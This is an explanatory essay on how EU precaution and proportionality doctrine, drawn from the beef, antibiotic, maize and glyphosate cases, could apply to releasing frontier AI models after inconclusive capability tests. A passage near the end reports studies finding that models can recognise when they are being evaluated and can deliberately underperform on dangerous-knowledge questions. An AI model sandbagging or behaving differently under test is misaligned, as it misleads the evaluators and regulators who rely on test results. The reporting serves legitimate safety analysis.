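# Precaution and proportionality in decisions to release frontier AI models

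## What the two principles mean and when they conflict

The precautionary principle allows authorities to take protective measures against a possible serious harm before scientists have established that it is real. The principle of proportionality requires a measure to suit its aim, restrict no more than necessary and avoid excessive burdens. European authorities have applied the two together to food safety for more than twenty years. Both now bear on whether, and on what terms, a company should release an advanced AI model.

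Suppose a developer has just trained a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Before release, the developer's staff test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone do severe harm, for instance by guiding an untrained person towards a biological weapon. The developer has a safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The framework describes a capability threshold for biology, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards.

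The test results are mixed. The model answers written questions about laboratory work as well as specialists do. But in a small experiment, people who had the model's help did only slightly better at a practical task than people without it, and the difference could be due to chance. The testers can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company still has to decide, and then explain its decision in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

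The developer could withhold the model, release it with no special protection, or release it with a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Classifiers cost money to run, and their mistakes would deny some biology students and virologists answers to harmless questions.

An adviser who follows the precautionary principle would tell the company to add protection now, without waiting for proof, because the possible harm is grave and there are real grounds for concern. The company should remove the protection later if better tests justify it. An adviser who follows proportionality would ask how much protection the suspicion warrants, and would object to withholding the whole model if a classifier on biology questions would be enough. So far, the two can agree on releasing the model with the classifier.

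In a second version of the case, the only change is that the company wants to release an open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters (weights) anyone can download. Nobody could undo the release, and users could run the model without the classifier. The only sure protection is to withhold the weights. The losses from doing so are certain, while the danger is still only suspected. The two advisers may now disagree, and how much they disagree depends on what exactly each principle requires.

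### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle began in German air-pollution law in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, according to Bourguignon's *The precautionary principle* (2015), a research paper for the European Parliament. The principle has no universally accepted definition. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rule is modest because it is limited to such threats and to cost-effective measures, and it rules out one reason for delay without requiring any particular action.

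Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012) bases EU environmental policy on the precautionary principle but does not define it. The next paragraph of the article requires the EU to also take account of the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of "action or lack of action" when it prepares that policy.

The General Food Law, the EU's basic regulation on food safety, defines the precautionary principle in Article 7(1) (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2002). If authorities assess the available information and identify a possibility of harmful effects on health, but scientific uncertainty persists, they may adopt provisional measures while they wait for the information that a fuller assessment needs. The article would not cover an authority that skipped the assessment or never meant to revisit its measure.

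The most detailed official account is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a set of guidelines from the EU's executive body. The Commission separated the decision whether to act from the decision how to act. Before acting, an authority needs an identified potential harm and a scientific evaluation that leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. It cannot then use the lack of a proven cause or a numerical probability to justify inaction. It should listen to a minority of scientists if they are credible. But it may still decide to do nothing, fund research or only warn the public. The Commission called the choice "eminently political" because it depends on how much risk a society will accept.

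The legal scholar Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, describes the typical case for precaution as one where science can "neither confirm nor exclude" harmful effects. The developer with the mixed biology tests is in that position. Leonelli also distinguishes between uncertainty about whether a hazard exists, about exposure in real conditions, and about which method of study to trust. An AI developer can easily face all three at once. It may not know whether the model has the ability, whether anyone would manage to use it outside the test, or whether the written exam or the practical experiment deserves more weight.

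Much of the disagreement over precaution arises because people use one name for two rules. The weak form allows precautions despite uncertainty, while the strong form requires them and usually makes whoever wants to go ahead first prove that it is safe. The Rio Declaration uses the weak form. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is a clear example of the strong form. It calls on authorities to take precautions against a threat of harm even without an established causal link, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

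Bourguignon divides interpretations of the precautionary principle into three, with a middle reading on which uncertainty justifies action but does not require it, and places legal texts on a scale of scientific confidence. The Rio Declaration is towards the top, where the evidence is strong. The Swedish environmental code and the French environmental charter are in the middle, and a 1990 ministerial declaration on the North Sea is far down, where harm is merely plausible. The same result on a biology test might therefore trigger precaution under one text but not under another. Bourguignon concedes that the scheme does not account for how severe the harm would be. This is a large omission for frontier models, because severity is the main reason to take weak evidence seriously.

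In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Sunstein argued that the strong form gives no direction at all. Every option, including inaction and regulation, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. He thinks the principle only seems to give guidance because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they focus on a vivid outcome while neglecting how improbable it is. A model that might help an attacker might also help a vaccine researcher, so by his argument a company that considers only the attacker would not be acting cautiously, because it would be ignoring the risk of withholding the model. Sunstein does not object to the weak form, which he called sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002).

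Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answered that the strong form is a workable rule that shifts the burden of proof on safety to firms, making it clear that they must research the risks of their products. This meets part of Sunstein's objection, because a rule on who must produce the evidence gives some direction. A developer that had run no biology tests would know to run them. The rule is less help to a developer that has run them in good faith and still can't tell whether its model is safe. Unless someone also settles how much proof of safety is enough, the burden may be impossible to meet, and then the rule works as a ban.

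EU law mostly stays near the weak end. Under Article 7, authorities "may" take precautions, and the Commission accepted that doing nothing can be right. The EU goes further for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Companies must get approval before selling these products, and the law treats each product as hazardous until the company has done the necessary scientific work. The Commission declined to make this a general rule. EU judges have leaned somewhat toward the strong end, holding in cases on antibiotics and medicines that authorities can have a duty to take precautions.

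### Proportionality and its three questions

Proportionality applies to every EU measure, not only precautionary ones. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the content and form of EU action must not go beyond what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) applies the same idea to individual rights. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, be necessary, and genuinely serve a general interest or protect the rights of others. An order to hold back a model would engage at least the developer's freedom to conduct a business, and perhaps its users' freedom to receive information, both of which the Charter protects.

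Judges usually break proportionality into three questions. ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, sets them out in order in its glossary entry *Proportionality*.

A measure must first be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may protect nobody. In that case, the measure fails before its costs are considered.

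A measure is necessary only if no milder one would work as well. For a decision to withhold a model, this means comparing withholding with milder options, such as releasing the model with a classifier or giving access only to vetted laboratories.

Balance, which lawyers also call proportionality in the narrow sense, means weighing the good the measure does against the harm it causes. The ACA-Europe version requires the benefit to exceed the harm, while the Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990) requires only that the disadvantages not be "disproportionate to the aims pursued". An authority that cannot estimate the benefit of a restriction, because it does not know whether the danger is real, will struggle to pass the ACA-Europe test but has a fair chance of passing the Court's.

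The necessity and balance questions both depend on a target that somebody has to set beforehand. Under Article 7(2) of the General Food Law, a precautionary measure may restrict trade only as much as is needed to achieve the EU's chosen level of health protection. Proportionality limits the measures used to reach that level but does little to determine the level itself. A society that tolerates almost no risk of an engineered epidemic can therefore justify heavy measures as "necessary" that a more risk-tolerant society could not.

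### Why they usually agree, and when they stop

In EU law the two principles are parts of one procedure. Article 7(1) of the food regulation permits precautionary measures, and Article 7(2) requires them to be proportionate and open to review within a reasonable time. Under the European Commission's guidelines, authorities that rely on precaution must likewise follow the ordinary principles of risk management. They must not aim for zero risk, and they should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect equally well, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. Authorities therefore use precaution to decide whether they may act yet and proportionality to decide what they may do. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds both principles in the EU's AI legislation, which bans a few uses of AI outright and sets graded duties for the rest.

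Precaution and proportionality conflict only when the possible harm is grave or irreversible, the evidence for it is weak, and the burdens of the restriction are certain. If the evidence were solid, the authority could restrict the model as ordinary prevention of a known danger. If the restriction imposed almost no burden, the balance would clearly favor it. And if the harm were mild or easy to reverse, the developer could release the model, watch what happened and fix any problems.

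When the conditions do coincide, weak evidence first makes it hard to judge whether a measure is necessary. To say that a classifier protects as well as withholding the model, someone must know roughly what the model can do and how often attackers would get past the classifier. Without that knowledge, an authority cannot rank measures by how well they protect, and it may be able to defend a heavier measure than it could if it knew more. The Commission recognised this problem and concluded that an incomplete risk assessment can narrow the options so much that a total ban, though often disproportionate, is sometimes the only possible response.

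As checks on precaution, the Commission says that the scientific evaluation must be as complete as possible and that a precautionary measure should be comparable in nature and scope to measures in equivalent fields where all the data exist. That comparison is hard to make for frontier models because it is not obvious whether the equivalent field is software, laboratory equipment or pathogens, and the choice changes which measures would count as comparable.

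Cautious risk assessment adds to the conflict between the two principles. The Commission said that it can be prudent to assume the worst case when data are poor. It also acknowledged that combining several such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but gives some assurance that the risk isn't underestimated. A precautionary adviser will accept the exaggeration for that assurance, but an adviser concerned with proportionality has to count it as a drawback, because it leads people to give up something real.

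The Commission did say that protecting public health outweighs economic considerations, so a developer's lost revenue counts for less than a credible threat of an epidemic. This priority does not help when the restriction itself harms health or safety, for example by depriving medical researchers of a useful tool. Sunstein's objection applies fully here, even to the weak form, because both options may harm health and only one of the harms is certain.

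Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution. The Commission observed that harms that surface years after exposure can be reduced only at the time of exposure. For an open-weight model, that time is the release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten a classifier or withdraw access later. Given the same inconclusive biology tests, a company could therefore consistently release a model through its own service and withhold the weights.

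### Whom the principles bind

None of these legal texts directly governs when a private company may release a model. Article 191 covers EU environmental policy, and Article 5(4) covers action by the EU. Under Article 51 of the Charter (European Union, 2012), the rights, and so the conditions for limiting them, apply to EU institutions and bodies, and to member states only when they implement EU law. According to Bourguignon, EU judges in a 2002 medicines case described the precautionary principle as a general principle requiring "competent authorities" to prevent specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment. That wording is broad enough to cover a model that might help to spread a disease or disable a power grid, but it places the duty on regulators.

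Outside Europe, even that is in doubt. In a 2002 speech quoted by Sunstein, John Graham, then a senior White House regulatory official, said that the United States supported precautionary approaches but recognised no universal precautionary principle, which he likened to a unicorn. American law does contain something similar under other names. The Clean Air Act, for example, calls for air-quality standards with an "adequate margin of safety".

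Companies can become bound by the principles in other ways. A public authority can place the burden on them, as the EU does when it requires drug makers to prove that a drug is safe before selling it. A company can also sign a code of practice into which regulators have written precautionary or proportionate duties. Or it can adopt the principles itself through its safety framework, by promising stronger safeguards whenever its tests fail to rule out a danger, or only once its tests have shown one.

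A company acting on its own framework also does several jobs that EU law assigns to different bodies. Leonelli describes an EU system in which scientific assessors inform the decision, and political authorities then decide how much risk is acceptable and are accountable for that choice. The developer with the mixed biology results wrote the threshold, runs the tests, judges whether a safeguard is excessive, and loses revenue if it delays release.

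## What evidence EU courts require before a precautionary measure

Before a company or regulator compares safeguards, it has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. EU judges have worked out much of their answer in cases about beef, animal feed, maize and weedkiller. Their judgments do not bind AI developers, but they are useful because the judges had to decide in real disputes how weak the evidence can be before a precaution becomes arbitrary.

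### The ban on British beef

On 20 March 1996 a committee of independent scientists advising the British government reported ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42. The committee had no direct evidence that the patients had caught it from cattle with BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease). But it could find no credible alternative, so it called exposure to BSE before 1989 "the most likely explanation". Two days later the EU's veterinary committee concluded that the available data could not prove that BSE passed to humans. It recommended stricter handling of meat, limits on animal feed and more research.

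The European Commission went much further. On 27 March it banned the United Kingdom from exporting cattle, beef, semen, embryos and products such as tallow and gelatin to any country in the world. The National Farmers' Union challenged the ban in *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1998), and the British government challenged it in *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v Commission* (1998). The Court of Justice upheld the ban in both cases on 5 May 1998. Later courts have often repeated its statement that, where the existence or extent of a risk to health is uncertain, the institutions need not wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent" (paragraph 63 of the first judgment and paragraph 99 of the second).

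The judges were less clear about how strong the evidence had been. In paragraph 31 of the farmers' case they said that the link between the two diseases had "ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility", but in paragraph 40 they called it a "probable link". They did not choose between these two standards. The change in the evidence seems to have mattered most. Vets had known about BSE since 1986, and both Britain and the EU had already regulated it, but the new cases significantly changed how dangerous it looked.

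Some parts of the ban had much weaker support than others. For muscle meat, the Court relied partly on one member of the veterinary committee, who pointed out that the reassuring data came from only nine cattle. It also noted that unannounced inspections had found many slaughterhouses breaking the safety rules. For semen and embryos, the Court found it enough that scientists had not definitively excluded transmission from parent to offspring. For tallow and gelatin, it simply approved of the Commission's caution while a fuller examination was under way.

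So once the Commission had real evidence for the main danger, it could temporarily ban related products for which it had almost no evidence. The time limit was important. The Commission had adopted the ban as a temporary emergency measure and promised inspections, scientific study and a review. It lifted the ban on semen after the veterinary committee gave an opinion.

### Virginiamycin and the bar on hypothetical risk

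The BSE judgments established that authorities may act early, but not how to tell real uncertainty from mere worry. The EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), addressed that question in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002).

Virginiamycin is an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of drugs that doctors can use against human infections. The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, and that the related human medicines would stop working. Denmark banned the additive based on a report by its veterinary laboratory. In the report, the laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but warned that this could change.

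According to Segnana's (2002) commentary on the case, *The Precautionary Principle*, the Commission then asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for advice. In July 1998 SCAN answered that the additive posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said a full risk assessment would need quantitative evidence of how much resistance passed from livestock to people. A week later Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, which gave further evidence that resistance could be transferred. SCAN replied that the study added nothing new.

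On 17 December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The court's president (1999) refused to suspend it in the meantime, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health. The court upheld the ban in September 2002.

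The central passage sets an upper and a lower limit on the evidence an authority needs. In paragraph 142 the judges said that the authority does not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk". In paragraph 143 they ruled out measures based on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Lawyers call a risk without scientific support a hypothetical risk. Between these limits, the risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time" (paragraph 144).

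The judges set a lower limit on the evidence because nobody can prove scientifically that adding an antibiotic to feed carries no risk now or in the future. If conjecture were enough, an authority could ban any additive it liked, and no company could ever produce the evidence to stop it.

The Court also said that an authority must consult experts before it acts, and under paragraph 159 their advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The authority may act without a full risk assessment when the data are too poor for one, but under paragraph 162 it must still assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, so that it can tell whether the danger exceeds the level it considers acceptable. An authority that chose not to do a more thorough assessment when it could have would fail this test, even if the danger later proved real.

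The court came close to rejecting the Council's handling of the rat study. The judges decided that SCAN's brief reply was not a scientific opinion, because the committee had not followed its own procedure or given reasons. They also refused to accept the views of a committee of national officials as a substitute, because that committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. An authority can do without its scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances (paragraph 270). The judges found such circumstances here, because the institutions already had enough information to interpret the study from SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments.

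### Departing from expert advice

Pfizer complained that the Council had overruled its own scientists. The Court answered in paragraph 201 that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". SCAN's members could describe the danger, but they had no democratic mandate to decide how much of it Europeans should accept. Under paragraph 199, an authority that disregards the scientists' opinion must explain why, and the scientific quality of its explanation must be "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion.

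The Council met this standard largely because it used SCAN's own analysis. It accepted much of what the committee found but disagreed about whether those findings were enough to act on, a position that is easier to defend than a claim that the scientists got the biology wrong.

Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, argues that the duty to give reasons keeps precaution from becoming arbitrary. Judges lack the expertise to check whether a scientific premise is true, but they can check whether the authority's conclusion follows from its premises and whether it has ignored evidence that contradicts them. Once an authority has published its reasons, new evidence can also force it to reconsider.

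Paskalev's example is a genetically modified potato that contained a gene for resistance to two antibiotics. The European Food Safety Authority had advised that the resistance was very unlikely to pass to humans, and that neither antibiotic was important in medicine. The World Health Organization then classed both as very important. The food authority kept its conclusion by saying that either reason alone would have been enough, and it lost a good deal of credibility as a result. The new classification would have caused it no trouble if it had never written down the second reason.

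Pfizer also argued that even if resistance spread, the harm would be limited, because Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, new antibiotics could replace the old ones, and only patients with weak immune systems were in danger. The judges replied that the Council had to consider the whole EU, that doctors benefit from having several antibiotics to choose from, and that protecting especially vulnerable patients is a legitimate aim. They gave particular weight to resistance being "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". The Council could therefore protect a class of medicines that doctors still used very little.

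### The proportionality ruling in Pfizer

Having lost on the evidence, Pfizer argued that the ban was disproportionate. The legal test was the usual one of suitability, necessity and balance, but judges give authorities a great deal of room in agricultural policy. They annul a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate", as the same judges explained in paragraph 325 of *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a parallel case about another of the four antibiotics.

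Pfizer also complained that the institutions had not carried out a proper cost-benefit analysis. In paragraph 410 the Court accepted that in decisions about risk such an analysis is "a particular expression of the principle of proportionality", so an authority that takes precautions must consider their disadvantages. The Court nonetheless rejected the complaint, and it did not require the Council to put a monetary value on the costs and benefits and show that the benefits were larger.

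A press summary in European Sources Online put the industry's likely loss from the ban at €180 million in revenue a year, and reported fears that European farmers would fall behind competitors who could still use the additives. But the judges repeated in paragraph 456 that public health takes precedence over economic considerations, and observed that farmers can raise animals without growth promoters, even if it costs more. The burden was easier to justify because the Council had described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

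The judges could strike this balance fairly easily, because they had to weigh the ban's protection of medicines against lost money and convenience, not against another medical benefit.

### Firmer evidence for national bans

National governments have found it harder than the Council to justify precautionary measures in court. In August 2000 Italy suspended trade in foods made from four lines of genetically modified maize. Companies had marketed the foods under a simplified EU procedure for new foods that are "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. Italy's public health institute had found traces of the modified proteins in the products, but no evidence that they were dangerous to eat.

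When the dispute reached the Court of Justice in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), the Court repeated that a precaution cannot rest on a hypothetical risk. Under paragraph 113 of the judgment, a government that uses the emergency clause in the EU's rules on new foods needs a risk assessment containing "specific evidence" from which it can reasonably conclude, on the most reliable science available, that the measure is necessary to keep potentially dangerous foods off the market. Traces of protein with no sign of harm would not seem to be enough, though the Court left the final decision to the Italian judges.

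*GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a case note on the judgment, asks in its subtitle whether both sides won. The companies did obtain a ruling that traces of modified protein did not by themselves rule out the simplified procedure, and governments obtained confirmation that they could act before a full risk assessment was possible.

The standard was higher still in *Fidenato* (2017). In 2013 Italy asked the Commission to take emergency measures against MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised in 1998, citing new studies by Italian research bodies. The Commission saw no urgency, but Italy banned cultivation anyway. The European Food Safety Authority later found nothing in the Italian material that changed its earlier conclusions. Prosecutors charged several farmers, including Giorgio Fidenato, with planting the maize in breach of the ban.

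The emergency clause in this case applied only where it was "evident" that an authorised product was likely to pose a serious risk. Italy relied on the precautionary principle to make up for gaps in its evidence, but the Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that the principle allows provisional measures while scientific uncertainty persists, but cannot replace the conditions of a stricter clause for products that scientists have already fully assessed. A government needs new and reliable evidence of a significant risk before it can unilaterally ban such a product.

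If EU countries regulated AI models in the same way, a national authority that wanted to block a model after an EU-level assessment could not rely on doubts the assessors had already considered. It would need new evidence, such as results from a better test or cases of actual misuse. An authority that was the first to assess the model would need less evidence.

### Relying on the seller's own tests

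For pesticides, the company that wants to sell the product produces most of the safety data. French activists challenged this arrangement in *Blaise* (2019). They had damaged containers of the weedkiller Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, in shops in south-west France. They argued in their defence that the EU's approval system for pesticides was incompatible with the precautionary principle, partly because the applicant carries out the safety tests and might be biased. The French criminal court asked the Court of Justice whether the activists were right.

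*Fact or Fiction*, an article on the case, explains that the judges had to decide what the precautionary principle requires of the legislature when it designs an approval procedure. They upheld the system. A company that wants to sell a dangerous substance should bear the burden of showing that it is safe, so the company should supply the tests and pay for them. If the state had to do the testing, taxpayers would pay instead.

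The Court attached conditions to this reasoning. EU rules prescribe how companies test pesticides and require them to submit the recent peer-reviewed literature on the substance along with their own results. The authorities must then assess the evidence independently and objectively. Paragraph 94 requires them to consider the most reliable data available and not to give the applicant's studies more weight automatically than other evidence. If the company has not shown that its product meets the safety requirements, the authorities must refuse approval, and they don't need a counter-study of their own to do so. They also cannot approve a pesticide without evidence on its long-term toxicity.

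The seller's own tests can therefore support a decision as long as others can challenge them. The judges would not have accepted a mere promise that a company's scientists acted in good faith, or a summary of favourable results that omitted the contrary literature.

### Whether the judges apply the test evenly

The courts use the same phrases about conjecture and the best available science in all these judgments, but they have reached very different outcomes. They let the Council ban virginiamycin against its own committee's advice, but did not let Italy ban maize based on its own studies. Critics conclude that EU judges apply the test unevenly, trusting EU institutions more than national governments.

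The usual reply is that a stricter standard for Italy is to be expected because the laws differ. The Council was changing the common rules for all member states and had wide discretion to do so. Italy was using an exception to depart from common rules, and the exception in *Fidenato* covered only evident and serious risks. EU scientists had also considered the Italian evidence and found nothing new in it.

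This reply is convincing for the maize cases, but it does not explain the unevenness among the EU's own measures. In *Alpharma*, the Commission never obtained an opinion from SCAN on the danger posed by the antibiotic bacitracin zinc. The judges had said that authorities could skip the committee only in exceptional circumstances, but they let the institutions rely on SCAN's opinions about other antibiotics and on general reports about resistance. Segnana describes this as a kind of leniency but defends the overall approach, because the judges insist on proper scientific procedure and let politicians decide how much risk is acceptable.

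A more basic objection is that authorities turn to precaution because science can't settle the question, then look to science to settle whether they may take precautions. Van Asselt and Vos point out this paradox in *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (2006), which Paskalev cites. It is less of a problem if scientists only have to show that a suspicion has some basis, as *Pfizer* formally requires, because that is much easier than showing that the suspicion is correct.

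Krajewski, in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, suggests that scholars have paid too much attention to the formulas in judgments. How closely judges examine uncertain expert assessments also depends on the institution they work in, including how likely they are to form their own view of the evidence. The test's wording may therefore be an unreliable guide to results if the test is applied to AI. The procedural requirements are a more reliable guide than the amount of proof that any one case appeared to require.

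### A checklist for an inconclusive model test

From these cases one can draw up six questions for an authority that is considering a precaution:

1. Can it name a specific harm and explain how the product would cause it?
2. Do any scientific data support the suspicion, apart from the fact that nobody has disproved it?
3. Has it assessed the evidence as thoroughly as the available time and data allow, with the help of independent experts?
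4. Has it looked beyond the results that the seller supplied?
5. If it rejects expert advice or contrary evidence, has it answered that evidence at the same scientific level?
6. Is the measure provisional, and does the authority know what evidence would change its mind?

In the earlier example of mixed biology tests, the developer's model did well on written questions but gave people little or no help in a practical experiment. A regulator with the necessary powers might have to decide whether these results justify any restriction.

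The feared harm is specific: the model would guide an untrained person through steps that now require expertise. The written answers are some evidence of this risk because they show that the model has relevant knowledge, although they don't show that a novice could use it in a laboratory. The evidence on virginiamycin was similar. Scientists had reason to think that resistance could spread but could not measure how much of it did. SCAN wanted that measurement before it would make a full assessment, but the judges allowed the ban without it.

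The practical experiment is the regulator's main difficulty because it is weak evidence against the regulator's case, and the regulator can't leave it out. The regulator might argue that the experiment had too few participants to detect a dangerous effect, or that they had too little time to learn to use the model. Either argument would be enough if the regulator supported it with an analysis as careful as the experiment. A general appeal to caution and the severity of biological weapons would not be enough.

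The third and fourth questions may well be harder to answer. So far the regulator has only the developer's tests. It would need to have independent specialists examine the methods and raw results, and to find out whether other laboratories have studied similar models. A regulator that refused to wait two weeks for a larger experiment would have to explain why, but it could act on the evidence it has if the experiment would take a year and the company plans to release the model on Monday.

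With those steps taken, the evidence would probably clear the lower limit in *Pfizer*. The regulator could then consider a provisional restriction, but would still have to decide which restriction would be proportionate. If the company had instead run no biology tests, and the regulator argued only that the model is larger than its predecessors and so might have learned something dangerous, that argument would be close to conjecture. The sensible response would be to require tests, since a complete lack of data is a poor basis for either banning the model or trusting that it is safe.

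A company can ask itself the same questions, but it should take more care with the fourth. The company is both the seller and the decision-maker, so nobody can reject its evidence unless it arranges for an outsider to do so.

### Where the comparison with feed and pesticides fails

The EU cases all concern fields with long scientific records. Toxicologists have established ways of studying doses, exposure and effects on animals, so the rules in *Blaise* could refer to standard methods. In the BSE cases, doctors had ten patients to examine. A developer about to release a model has no patients or contaminated herds to study, and no agreed method for turning a test score into the probability of an attack. The "best available" evidence may be experiments that its own staff designed a month ago. If judges insisted on the kind of record that exists for pesticides, almost any fear about a new model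 would count as hypothetical, but if they accepted whatever evidence was available, the bar on conjecture would have little effect.

AI models also change much faster than the products in these cases. Virginiamycin was the same compound when SCAN examined it in 1998 and when the judges ruled in 2002. A developer can retrain a model or connect it to new software within weeks, and either change may make earlier tests a poor guide to what the model can do. EU judges assess a measure on the information the authority had, or should have had, when it acted, as the Court of First Instance confirmed in paragraph 248 of *Alpharma*. This protects the authority from being judged in hindsight, but a restriction on a model that changes every few weeks may be lawful when the authority adopts it and badly out of date long before any court examines it.

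The last difference is that the danger in these AI cases comes from people who intend to do harm. The judges in *Pfizer* treated risk as depending on how likely a product is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. For a feed additive, scientists can study that likelihood in animals and bacteria. For an AI model, it depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, what they already know, and whether they keep trying after a safeguard stops them. Volunteers in an experiment may give up where a determined attacker would not. A model could also have a dangerous ability for years without anyone using it to attack.

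Human attackers also complicate the demand for transparency. SCAN could publish its opinion on virginiamycin without increasing the risk it had assessed, but a developer that published every detail of its biology tests might show an attacker which steps the model handles best and where the safeguards are weak. The developer could give the full results to a regulator and vetted outside experts, and publish a shorter account. The public would then have to trust those experts on the details, which is less openness than the judges expected of the EU's scientific committees.

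## Reading capability tests that neither show nor exclude danger

A developer has to get the scientific support that EU judges ask for mainly from its capability tests. It cannot choose safeguards until it has used the results to make a finding on each capability threshold in its safety framework.

### From test scores to a finding

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and nine of them contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. To set a threshold, staff usually begin with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm, and then describe the ability that would make this possible. OpenAI's framework puts a model at the "High" level in biology if it could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance"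 in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

No developer can directly test whether a model would enable novices to build a weapon, because that would mean asking novices to build one. Staff instead test for parts of that ability. They might give the model exam questions in virology, ask it to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, or have volunteers plan a harmless project with its help. They need a comparison for each test, such as the scores of human experts or of volunteers who have only the internet. Someone then has to judge whether the results together amount to the ability described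 in the threshold.

That last step is hard to do by formula, because "meaningful" and "significantly" do not correspond to any score. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. A numerical threshold lets outsiders check whether a company followed its own rule, but someone must still judge beforehand that danger starts at, say, 80% on a virology exam. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

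### Why the results are often ambiguous

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, so a more capable model can't score noticeably higher. A saturated test can still show that a model has at least a certain ability, but it can't show the upper limit of that ability. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not estimate an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

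Evaluators who run out of hard tasks have to rely more on what the developer tells them. When METR (2026) assessed the next model, Mythos 5.1, in September, its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. This evaluation falls well short of the independent assessment that EU judges required in *Blaise*.

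A low score may also mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability, a task researchers call elicitation. In the public log of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It considered a serious underestimate unlikely. It also extended the time between evaluations from three months to six, because short deadlines had led to rushed elicitation. The change was probably sensible, but it meant a new ability could go unnoticed for longer.

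Some models can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do worse on it. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping their scores on other questions. The experiment shows that models can fail selectively when instructed to, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted.

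Saturated tests, weak elicitation and models that hold back all make models look less capable than they are. A high score is still largely reliable evidence of ability, but a low or middling score is poor evidence that the ability is absent. If these were the only problems, a developer should assume that its models are somewhat more dangerous than they look. But the gap between test tasks and real harm can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

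### What a laboratory trial could and could not exclude

An uplift study measures how much better people do a dangerous task, or a related one, with a model than without it. Two such studies from February 2026 gave very different impressions.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices work on biology problems at a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, the novices with AI did better than the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

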